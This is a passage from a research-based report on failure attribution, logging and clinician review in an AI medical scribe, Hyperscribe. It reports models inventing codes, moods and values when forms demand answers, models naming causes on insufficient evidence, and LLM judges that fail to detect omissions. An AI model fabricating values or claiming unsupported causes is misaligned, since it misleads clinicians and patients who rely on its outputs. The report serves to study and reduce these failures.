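Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, measured how much that lookup would catch. They took hospital discharge summaries, marked the phrases that needed a SNOMED CT code, and asked three models to supply the codes from memory. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other model in Hyperscribe, the results per 100 codes were roughly:

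- 19 that don't exist in the current US release;
- 42 that exist but don't match the answer key;
- 39 that match.

A lookup removes the 19 nonexistent codes but leaves the 42. SNOMED had retired some of the nonexistent codes, and others belonged to another country's edition, so the lookup has to use the right release.

The 42 is probably too high. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells medical language software, and they used that software to help write the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their product. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than Emtelligent's software would be marked wrong even if a clinician would accept it. The 19 doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether a code is in the release.

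Hyperscribe doesn't depend on a model's memory for codes. Born and colleagues tested a method closer to its approach, in which the model picks out a phrase, a search returns the five closest SNOMED CT concepts, and the model chooses one. Invented codes almost disappeared: GPT-5.2 produced none and the two Claude models produced one each. But the models recovered only about a quarter of the codes in the answer key. A model can't choose the right concept if the search doesn't return it. Born and colleagues used a basic, untuned search, so a good terminology service may do much better. KIRI, an open-source system built around a dictionary, invented no codes and recovered 77.9%, after training on examples from the same dataset.

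ICD-10 adds rules that a lookup can't apply. The US version has about 78,000 codes, and some combine two facts. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) explains that E11.65 covers both diabetes and high blood sugar, so a system that codes only the diabetes uses a real code but loses the high blood sugar. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a patient whose slipped disc (M51.27) makes it hard to walk. Coders shouldn't add R26.2 for the difficulty walking because the disc explains it, but models often do. Models also code suspected conditions as confirmed, which outpatient coding rules discourage, so "It might be pneumonia" becomes a diagnosis of pneumonia with a code that any validator will accept.

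### When the form has no place for "not stated"

A conversation may not supply every detail a form requires. In a sample transcript in Canvas Medical's *Creating, Implementing, and Extending an AI Scribe Parser*, a patient takes something for high blood pressure but can't remember what, and the entry under current medications ends "names not provided". A clinician can record that gap in a free-text note, but not in a form with a compulsory drug code.

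*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do with such a form. In one set of tasks, each of 20 support tickets had details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. The form asked for the customer's mood, the main complaints and a representative quote. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it never made anything up. When it had to fill in every field of the form, it invented a mood for all 20 customers. When the form also offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer, it again made nothing up.

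Free-text fields were much safer than closed lists. On the same 20 forms, GPT-5.5 invented no quotes, because it could write "no quote available" instead. The mood field accepted only listed values, so GPT-5.5 could not add a disclaimer there. The prescription schema above has the same weakness, because "substitutions" must be "allowed" or "not_allowed" even if nobody discussed generics.

An "insufficient evidence" option doesn't stop every model from inventing answers. In a second set of tasks, about reactions to social media posts whose replies were missing, all nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials when they had the option. Telling models not to infer the mood made no difference for four of the six that Usman tested with a compulsory form. Usman worked alone and used synthetic, non-medical tasks, so the rates may not carry over to consultations. But Hyperscribe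 customers can connect a model of their choice, and an option that works with one model may have no effect on another.

Some models refused to fill in the form. In all 40 trials on the missing replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in prose why it couldn't answer. A validator would record that as an unexpected output format, the same label that Shah and colleagues give to one of Hyperscribe's two main errors, and Hyperscribe would then retry. The published error categories don't separate refusals from broken JSON, so a "recovered" error could be one where the model first refused, then supplied a value on retry.

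Schema designers can make the problem worse in other ways. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open-weight models pad their lists when a schema sets a minimum number of items. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a required field they can't read with a default, such as the first value on the list. That works for a benchmark, but in a patient's chart such a default would record a value as a clinical fact only because it was listed first.

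A "not stated" option also needs a clear meaning, so that a patient who said they had no allergies isn't confused with one who was never asked. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) had models fill in 17 fields from discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Three differently worded prompts gave moderately consistent answers, with a median agreement of about 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", most of the disagreement disappeared. The models were fairly consistent about whether a finding was present, but much less consistent about whether the note had denied it or never mentioned it.

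Requiring a supporting quotation for every value helps with this, because software can search the transcript for the quoted words and reject the value if they aren't there. In Usman's tickets, such a check would have caught all 20 invented moods, since there was nothing to quote. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, requires both safeguards, with null for anything the document doesn't answer and a location on the page for every value. The quotation has to be verbatim, because a simple search can't verify paraphrases, which Murin's evidence field also accepted. Even a verbatim quotation may not support its value. The winning team in the order-extraction competition scored only 63.0 for citing the right lines.

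The remaining choice is to ask the clinician. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) looks at how software can do this when the transcript lacks something that a note, code or order needs. Questions take up time that a scribe is supposed to save, so a system can't ask about every empty field. It should ask about a missing drug name, but probably not about a missing preference about generics.

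### Do strict formats make models less accurate?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats lowered accuracy more. Critics soon replied that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On maths, science and logic problems, asking lowered the scores of six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models they tested lost almost nothing when asked for a format, and some gained. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found roughly the reverse in November. Asking for JSON had a small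 and inconsistent effect, while enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that enforcement can't hurt if the comparison is fair, and they offer a proof. Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by that step's *Z*, so for an answer of *T* tokens

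P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

with *t* = *T* in the last factor. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer either rises or stays the same. In their experiments on open-weight models with matched prompts, constrained decoding did as well as free generation or better.

The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. This assumption is often false for a scribe, because the correct answer to a compulsory field may be that nobody mentioned the information. In the refills example, the probability of the correct answer falls from 60% to zero. The proof also treats the correct answer as one exact string, but the same JSON object can be written with different spacing or with its fields in a different order. A grammar that blocks the version a model would normally write may lead the model to write a less familiar one.

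That might help explain the results in Ray (2026). *The Constraint Tax* tested a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on turning requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid entry for 180 minutes. Retries would not have helped, since there was no invalid output to trigger one.

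The loss is probably much smaller for Hyperscribe, which uses large commercial models and mostly extracts facts instead of solving problems. In the meeting-transcript test by Singh and colleagues, enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. A clinic that connects a small model to keep patient data on its own machines has more reason to worry, and should compare accuracy on its own cases with and without enforcement.

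Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format in a separate step. Hyperscribe's free-text instructions, which come before the strict fields, may protect accuracy in the same way.

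## Can a fault be traced to the stage that caused it?

Failure attribution means finding the stage where a mistake entered. When a Hyperscribe command is valid but wrong, an investigator can do this by comparing the stored layers. The investigator first checks whether the command follows from the parameters. If it does, they check the parameters against the instruction, then the instruction against the transcript, and finally the transcript against the recording. They stop at the first layer that doesn't follow from its input, and the stage that produced that layer is the suspected source of the mistake.

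In the faulty lisinopril run, the Prescription command matches its parameters, and the parameters match the instruction to start lisinopril. But the instruction doesn't match the transcript, in which the clinician decides to wait, so the fault lies in instruction detection. If "let's wait" were missing from the transcript, the investigator would have to play the recording to find out whether the clinician said it.

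If an order is missing, the investigator has no command to trace back from. They have to find the remark in the recording or transcript and follow it forwards until it disappears.

Each comparison also depends on what the investigator counts as a departure. An instruction is always shorter than the conversation behind it, so it always leaves something out. Fox and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the review instruction could move the share of verified errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. A lenient investigator and a strict one could examine the same four layers and blame different stages.

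They could also disagree about what "caused" means. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, blame the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the step to blame is

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an exception. If a later component had the job of catching the mistake and missed it, the fault is assigned to that component. Suppose the speech recogniser mistranscribes the drug in a refill request as one the patient has never taken, and the command stage, which has the full chart, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the fault lies with speech recognition, but under the exception it lies with the command stage if checking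 refills against the chart is that stage's job. An engineer would probably want to fix both stages.

### What the log has to contain

When audit logging is enabled, Hyperscribe records the prompt, response, token counts, timing and model settings for each call to a language model, labelled by stage. Shah and colleagues also describe summaries of each processing round and a conversation history for each instruction. An investigator needs the prompt as well as the response to tell whether a stage departed from its input.

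Chen and colleagues measured how much each step's inputs help in tracing a failure. They had a language model look for the step responsible in 220 failed runs from three systems in which language models plan, use tools and pass work along. The model found the right step in 30% of runs when given complete logs, 19% without each step's inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system.

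*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests a fault that resembles a wrong drug code. An automated workflow has to update a particular record, but at one step the researchers insert a reference to a different one. The reference is valid, so the later steps process it normally, and only a final check reveals that the wrong record changed. Five models then read the logs to find the step where the fault began. With full logs, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only metadata, such as event types, statuses and tool names, they still detected nearly every failure but located at most 0.5% of the origins. They usually picked the step where the failure became visible.

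Accuracy fell to zero for all five models when only the reference chosen at each step was removed from the logs. The test design partly guarantees this, because without those references the logs of two runs with different origins are identical. But a scribe's log can have the same gap. If it records timings and error codes but no instructions, an engineer can see that a round ran slowly or failed, but not why the system drafted lisinopril.

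An investigator needs more than the logs of model calls. Ordinary software, such as a drug code search or a chart query, can also return a wrong result, and the clinician may have edited the command. Canvas Medical's *Audit Logging and Telemetry* describes a separate change history that records who created or revised an entry and when. Investigators can join that history to the model logs only if both contain the same identifiers for the patient, note, session, round and instruction.

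The log also has to be trustworthy, especially when a vendor investigates its own product. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a chronological record that exposes any later tampering.

### When a stored layer shows the cause

A stored layer reliably shows what caused the next stage's output if that stage depends on the layer and can't get the same information elsewhere. Hyperscribe's parameter stage nearly meets both conditions because it receives only one instruction and minimal demographics. If the instruction names lisinopril and the parameters contain the code for lisinopril, the drug almost certainly came from the instruction. If the stage could also read the transcript, the drug might have come from there instead.

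An engineer can test whether a stage depends on a layer by editing the layer and rerunning the stage. For example, changing "lisinopril" to "amlodipine" in the instruction should also change the drug code. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so the engineer needs to run both versions several times. When Chen and colleagues let their investigating model rerun the system from suspected steps, the model's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

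Written reasoning offers no such guarantee. Some models write out steps before they answer, but the answer may depend on something the model left out, or the steps may justify an answer it would have given anyway. No software makes the answer depend on those steps, whereas the parameter stage can get information about the conversation only through the instruction.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues also found information in models' internal activations that was missing from their written answers, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). They asked small open-weight models to name the step that made a run fail, then trained a simple classifier to find that step from the models' activations. On short logs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time, while the classifier found it 47.6% of the time. The classifier learned from labelled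 examples, which may account for some of the difference.

Reasoning text can still help locate a fault. When Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, removed it from the logs of an agent that plays text games, three models became 42 to 46 percentage points worse at finding planted errors. But the planted errors had left unusual wording in the reasoning, and a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning on its own found all of them. Real errors may be less obvious. Hyperscribe uses models that don't reason at length before answering, so anyone tracing a fault in it has only the layers to examine.

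### How the chart and later rounds complicate the trace

The command stage has access to the full chart, so its output can differ from the parameters without being wrong. In the lisinopril example, it added the patient's usual pharmacy. To judge whether that was correct, an investigator needs the chart as it stood during the visit, because someone may have changed the pharmacy since.

Commands can also come from a questionnaire or a note template, and may then have no instruction behind them. Earlier commands serve as context for later rounds, so an instruction may have come from a command already in the note, and comparing it with only the latest piece of transcript isn't enough.

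A fault is harder to trace when the clinician revises a decision. If the lisinopril conversation is split between two chunks, the Prescription from the first can wrongly stay in the note after the clinician says "let's wait" in the second. An investigator who traces the Prescription back arrives at the first round, where the clinician did say to start the drug and every layer follows correctly from the one before. Comparing the layers therefore reveals no fault in any of the four stages, even though the Prescription is wrong.

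The fault is in the second round, which failed to remove the Prescription. To find a fault like this, the investigator has to check every later round for something that should have changed the command. The log therefore has to record every version of each command and the round that produced it.

### A fault traced and a fault left unexplained

Shah and colleagues' main example of a fault successfully traced to its stage is speaker misattribution, which came up in 8 of the 107 comments they collected from clinicians using Hyperscribe between September and December 2025. One clinician wrote that "it misattributed her discussion of her dad's psychiatric issues as her issues". The team traced the failure to the prompt for instruction detection, which was vague about identifying speakers, and rewrote it to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members.

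The team also switched to a speech-to-text provider with better speaker recognition. Complaints about misattribution then fell to two. Because the team changed both the prompt and the provider, we can't tell how much the prompt contributed to the fall. The numbers are also small, and they count only comments that clinicians chose to send, without the total number of visits for comparison.

The quoted complaint does suggest that the prompt mattered. The patient was the person speaking, so the transcript could have labelled her words correctly and the model could still have misjudged whose illness she was describing. Better speaker recognition wouldn't prevent that mistake, though it would help if her father had been in the room and the transcript had attributed his words to her. Shah and colleagues don't say how many of the eight complaints were of each kind.

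The team could separate the two effects by running the same recordings through both speech-to-text providers, then processing each set of transcripts with both the old prompt and the new one. Comparing the four sets of notes would show what each change did alone and whether they worked better together.

A new provider can also bring new errors. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, tested three transcription tools on two practice consultations between medical students and actors. AssemblyAI assigned the fewest words to the wrong speaker (1.4%, compared with 3.6% for NotebookLM), but it got more words wrong (10.4%, compared with 4.0%). They chose NotebookLM for the main study of 12 consultations, where it made speaker errors in 7.3% of turns. The words it got wrong included the drug name lisinopril.

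Labelling speakers is even harder when relatives join the conversation. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, note that family members in Indian consultations often speak for the patient, while most speech recognition systems were trained on conversations between two people. Hyperscribe's new prompt mentions family speakers, but it would still depend on the speaker labels in the transcript to identify them.

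Shah and colleagues also give an example of an investigation that hadn't found the cause. Their list of possible outcomes includes complex problems that need extended research, with the example "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)". This means that one patient's information ended up with another's, which is among the most serious errors in a medical record. They don't say how often it happened or whether anyone later explained it.

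Comparing layers might not help trace such a fault. If the software attached a recording to the wrong patient's note, the transcript would still match the recording, and each later layer would match the one before. If it failed to clear the previous patient's commands from memory, those commands would enter a later round as context. These causes are guesses, but in both cases the error lies in how the software handles sessions rather than in any single stage. An investigator could use patient and session identifiers on every log entry to find it.

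### How well people and models find faults in other systems

Shah and colleagues don't report how often their traces identify the right stage, or whether two investigators would agree. Most of the relevant evidence comes from systems in which several language models or tools take turns on a task. Zhang and colleagues had three experts find the decisive error in 184 failed runs. The experts spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. Automated methods did much worse, with best results of 53.5% for identifying the responsible component and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

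Newer models are better at finding the step that caused a fault. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested five commercial models on logs from the same dataset. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. GPT-4o's best scores in the 2025 study were 26% for the short logs and 12% for the long ones.

One round of Hyperscribe should be easier to investigate, because it always runs the same four stages in the same order. A random guess at the faulty stage would be right a quarter of the time. But a visit of twenty rounds produces eighty stage outputs, and later outputs can revise earlier ones. *DeFA* (2026) handles long logs by first mapping how information passed between steps. In its worked example, one component retrieves a table of film rankings, another compares two of the rankings, and a third outputs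 the count. *DeFA* correctly identifies the middle step, the comparison, as the source of the error, much as an investigator would trace an error to the lisinopril instruction.

Early errors can be harder to find. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, accuracy in finding errors was 8% for those in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third, though the other two systems didn't show this pattern. An early mistake may look ordinary until something fails later. If a scribe misheard a drug name as another real drug, the error would look ordinary in every layer after the recording.

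Results from planted errors can be a misleading guide to performance on natural ones. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that sees only the words of the current turn. The classifier located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The planted and natural errors came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference. Zhu and Pu's five models, which did well on planted faults, found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected.

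The position of errors can also inflate scores. If most of a scribe's faults arise in instruction detection, a tool that always selects that stage will look accurate without examining anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures accuracy as the gain over a guess based on position alone.

Sometimes no single stage is the right one to blame for a fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked the steps they thought had caused failures in 289 runs, and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that several steps can each reasonably be blamed. Hyperscribe's misattribution problem may be an example, if a poor speaker label and a vague prompt both contributed.

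A model may also name a cause when the evidence is insufficient to identify one. Zhu and Pu gave their five models pairs of identical logs from runs with different origins, and told them to say if the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. When the prompt told the models to rule out the alternatives first, the rate fell to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for the other two. A clinic that uses a model to investigate errors should test it on some cases where the evidence is insufficient.

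Fixed rules may be more conservative. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that extracts structured data from datasheets, which is closer to a scribe than a general-purpose agent is. A set of rules, with no language model, checked the log of each tool call for faults. Compared with 27 human judgements, the rules raised no false alarms on the 21 clean cases but caught only three of the six problems. Six problems are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the three misses are a reason to keep people involved.

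### How errors accumulate

If four stages each handle an item correctly with probability *p*, fail independently, and never repair earlier mistakes, the share of items that come out correct is *p*⁴. That share is 92% when *p* is 98%, and 81% when *p* is 95%.

Real stages can repair errors as well as add them. If a share *e* of items is wrong on entering a stage, which repairs a share *r* of those and spoils a share *n* of the correct ones, the share wrong afterwards is

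*e*′ = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*n*

For example, 5% of items might be wrong in the transcript. If instruction detection repairs a fifth of those but introduces errors into 4% of the correct items, 7.8% are wrong in the instructions. An engineer who looked only at the rise from 5% to 7.8% would miss the repairs. A change to the prompt could reduce both the new errors and the repairs, leaving the total about the same.

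In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) observed errors being carried forward, repaired and made worse. They staged consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, in which an interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. Two commercial scribes received both the original speech and the interpretation. One carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12.

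In one scene, the interpreter changed a Tylenol dose from every six hours to every four, but both notes had the correct six. In another, the patient mentioned not hearing well and the interpreter left it out. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", turning the omission into a false denial. Rabotin and colleagues had only the final notes, so they couldn't tell whether the speech recognition had failed on the Spanish or the language model had received the Spanish and not used it. A stored transcript could show which had happened.

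A good transcript doesn't guarantee a good note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the two separately for six products. One product had a "good" transcript and an "excellent" note, and another had the reverse. Many of the transcript errors were repeated or missing words that didn't affect the overall content, so a language model could easily correct them.

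Hyperscribe can also accumulate errors from one round to the next. A wrong diagnosis drafted in the second round becomes context for the third and may affect how the model interprets a new symptom. A later round can correct the diagnosis, but it may also need to correct everything that followed from the error.

### Does a fix to one stage leave the others alone?

Shah and colleagues write that they fixed the misattribution by changing only the prompt for instruction detection, "without needing to re-validate or re-engineer other pipeline stages". Their claim overlooks the new speech-to-text provider, which changed the transcript stage. It is also hard to reconcile with their rule that every change must go through the full set of benchmark cases before release.

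The claim is right about engineering. A team can rewrite one prompt without changing the code for the other stages, which is an advantage over a scribe that does everything in one step. The claim is also right that a new instruction prompt doesn't affect how the system transcribes a given recording.

The parameter and command stages differ because a new prompt changes what they receive. Suppose the old prompt turned a father's bipolar disorder into the patient's, and the new one produces an instruction that correctly mentions the father. The parameter stage now has to handle a relative's illness. If it drops the word "father" when it looks up the code, the disorder is again attributed to the patient. Tests from before the change might never have included such an instruction. A later stage may also have been compensating for a quirk of the old prompt, and that compensation could now cause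 errors.

The stored layers can reduce the work of retesting. Engineers can run the old and new prompts on the same transcripts and compare the resulting instructions. The team can then concentrate on cases where the instructions, or any other inputs to the later stages, differ. Random variation between runs makes the comparison harder to interpret, and a changed command can affect the following rounds, so the comparison helps set priorities but doesn't replace a test of the whole pipeline.

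The benchmark may not test the other half of the misattribution fix, the switch to a new speech-to-text provider. Each case contains a transcript, a note and the patient's history. If Hyperscribe generates its test notes from that stored transcript, as the description suggests, changing the provider has no effect on the score. To test the switch, the team would need to run recordings with several speakers through both providers and compare the resulting commands.

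## Can the signing clinician use the trace to find errors?

Engineers can trace an error only after someone has noticed it, and that person is usually the clinician who signs the note. A clinician with a few minutes between patients needs to see quickly what a sentence in the draft is based on and what the draft has left out. Prompts and token counts don't help with either task. Some products already help clinicians check the basis for a sentence, but finding omissions is much harder.

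### Links from the note to its source

Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, calls its version of the trace Linked Evidence. When the clinician highlights any text in the draft, the software highlights the transcript passage it came from. Double-clicking the passage plays the original audio.

The trace could help a clinician find errors such as the false aspirin allergy in the August 2026 census. A clinician who highlighted the allergy would see the question about allergies with no clear answer after it, and could play the recording to confirm that the answer is inaudible. Links suit unsupported additions because the clinician can see the wrong text on the screen and select it.

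A link is only as good as the software's choice of passage. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe one method in detail. Their interface displays AI summaries of a patient's past records, so it isn't a scribe, but the links work in a similar way. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it, scrolled to a matching sentence. To find the match, the software turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares vectors by their cosine similarity:

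similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software links to the sentence with the highest score and labels the match "verified" if the score is at least 0.70. The team chose that threshold by having clinicians review the links, and did not formally validate it.

Two sentences can be similar and still contradict each other. "The patient is allergic to aspirin" and "the patient is not allergic to aspirin" share a subject and nearly all their words, so they could easily score above 0.70. A clinician who relies on the "verified" label instead of opening the link will miss the contradiction.

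The interface also shows only one source sentence for each claim, which keeps it simple but can hide a change of mind. In the lisinopril example, a link from the wrong Prescription would probably lead to "let's start lisinopril", and the clinician would have to read on to find "let's wait" 19 seconds later. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* has a similar example, in which a patient says they take Prozac, then corrects this to Lexapro. If the note said Prozac, a link could take the clinician to a line where the patient says Prozac.

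Abridge tries to catch such errors before the clinician sees the draft. One model grades how well the transcript supports each claim, on a five-step scale from "directly supported" to "contradiction". A second system then corrects or deletes each flagged claim, or dismisses the flag. On Abridge's own benchmark, the first model caught 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Abridge doesn't report how often the model flags correct sentences.

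Hyperscribe stores most of what such a link would need, so software could follow the stored layers from a command back to the chunk of transcript behind it. However, the four fields Shah and colleagues list for an instruction don't include the transcript lines it is based on. A link built from those fields would take the clinician to the right part of the conversation, but they would have to find the sentence themselves. Canvas could have the model cite the lines it used, but those citations could also be wrong.

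### Tests of linked summaries

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Parambath and colleagues tested their interface with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians. Each spent about half an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while using summaries of two synthetic charts. Participants gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. Many liked being able to check a surprising statement without searching through a long note.

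The study measured usability and didn't count the errors that participants found. It also had no comparison group using ordinary citations. One participant said the links made it "much easier to trust the summary", which is only a benefit if the summary is accurate. The participants were volunteers, and 61 of the 107 people who expressed interest didn't complete a session.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, did measure accuracy. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the EHR, and for the others they also had an AI summary with its source notes listed at the end.

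The summaries made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.30 without, and answered 86.7% of questions correctly with a summary and 88.1% without. When they had a summary, they used nothing else for 69.5% of the questions. That share was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures, but only 27.6% for questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril.

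Physicians valued the references but found it a nuisance to scroll to the bottom of the summary to see them. One suggestion was to show them when the cursor hovers over the text. Because every summary had references, we can't tell from the pilot what the references contributed. We also can't tell from either study whether a clinician with links would find more errors in a scribe's draft than one without.

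### How carefully do clinicians check?

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real content wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

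The vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes. Physicians made no changes to 143 of these (14.9%). In the median note they changed 9% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so many of the unedited notes may have needed no editing, and the 14.9% doesn't show that physicians were careless. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how carefully a physician checked. Correcting a dangerous dose might change one word in 300, while a physician who dislikes the scribe's style could rewrite half the note and leave the wrong dose in it. The ratings can't be used to estimate how many errors physicians missed, because they include only the errors physicians noticed.

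In 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians missed errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, though not in clinical notes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the four drafts that contained errors, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

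The miss rate for clinical notes could be higher or lower than for replies to messages. A clinician signing a note was present for the conversation and may remember that the patient said something different. But a note can be much longer than a reply, and by the end of a clinic the clinician can confuse one visit with another.

One likely reason for the missed errors is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. Experience can encourage this bias. At the rate UC Davis physicians reported, a clinician would come across a potentially serious error in only about one draft in 19, so skimming might start to seem reasonable. A clinician who skims past an error may never hear about it and so have no reason to start reading carefully again.

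A link to the source could reduce automation bias by making a sentence quicker to check, or increase it by reassuring clinicians who never click. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) cite research in which explanations of an AI system's output didn't consistently lead people to trust it the right amount. They argue that source links help only reviewers who have the time, knowledge and authority to act on what they find. Their own evidence comes from Reddit threads, only a few of them about AI documentation, so it's better for suggesting problems than for showing how common they are.

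A clinician may lack the knowledge needed to check a note against its trace. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians described their approach as "trust but verify", and some admitted that they trusted the scribe more than they should. One assumed that it was accurate for visits in languages the physician didn't speak. A link to the original words wouldn't help that physician without a translation, which could have its own errors.

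### Missing text has nothing to click

The census note that omits the gastroenteritis diagnosis correctly records the clinician's advice to the patient. A clinician could click every sentence, find that the transcript supports it, and still not notice the missing diagnosis. To notice it, they would have to remember the diagnosis or read the transcript from the beginning.

Vendors and hospitals often hand this checking to a model judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the draft and reports problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues, who also produced the census, tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026). They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy omits a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it adds or alters one.

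The team first considered using clinicians' notes from public datasets as the clean versions. It audited 98 of them with language models, and every one had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. So the team had models list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and then introduced the errors. Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in the note.

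The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the clean one, with ties counting as half:

*D* = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)

A judge that guesses at random gets 0.5. One judge in the study gave the note with an omission a lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

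Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information as well as false statements, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Even those scores overstate how well a judge would do in a clinic, where it would have no clean copy for comparison. On single notes, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged more than 40% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of complete ones.

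Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves nothing in the note for the judge to check. A language model works by relating pieces of its input to one another. An invented allergy is one of those pieces, so the judge can look for support for it in the transcript. When an allergy is missing from the note, the judge has to work out from the transcript what the note should contain.

Rewording the judge's instructions helped only a little. Composo, the team's employer, runs a judge of this kind for its customers, with instructions that include the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line didn't improve detection. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6%, with false alarms on 12.1% of clean notes. A hospital whose vendor offers automatic quality checks should therefore ask whether those checks cover omissions.

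People may not have the same blind spot. In Biro and colleagues' study of patient messages, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Having the source is of limited help because the clinician still has to read it and look for what was left out.

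### Checking the note fact by fact

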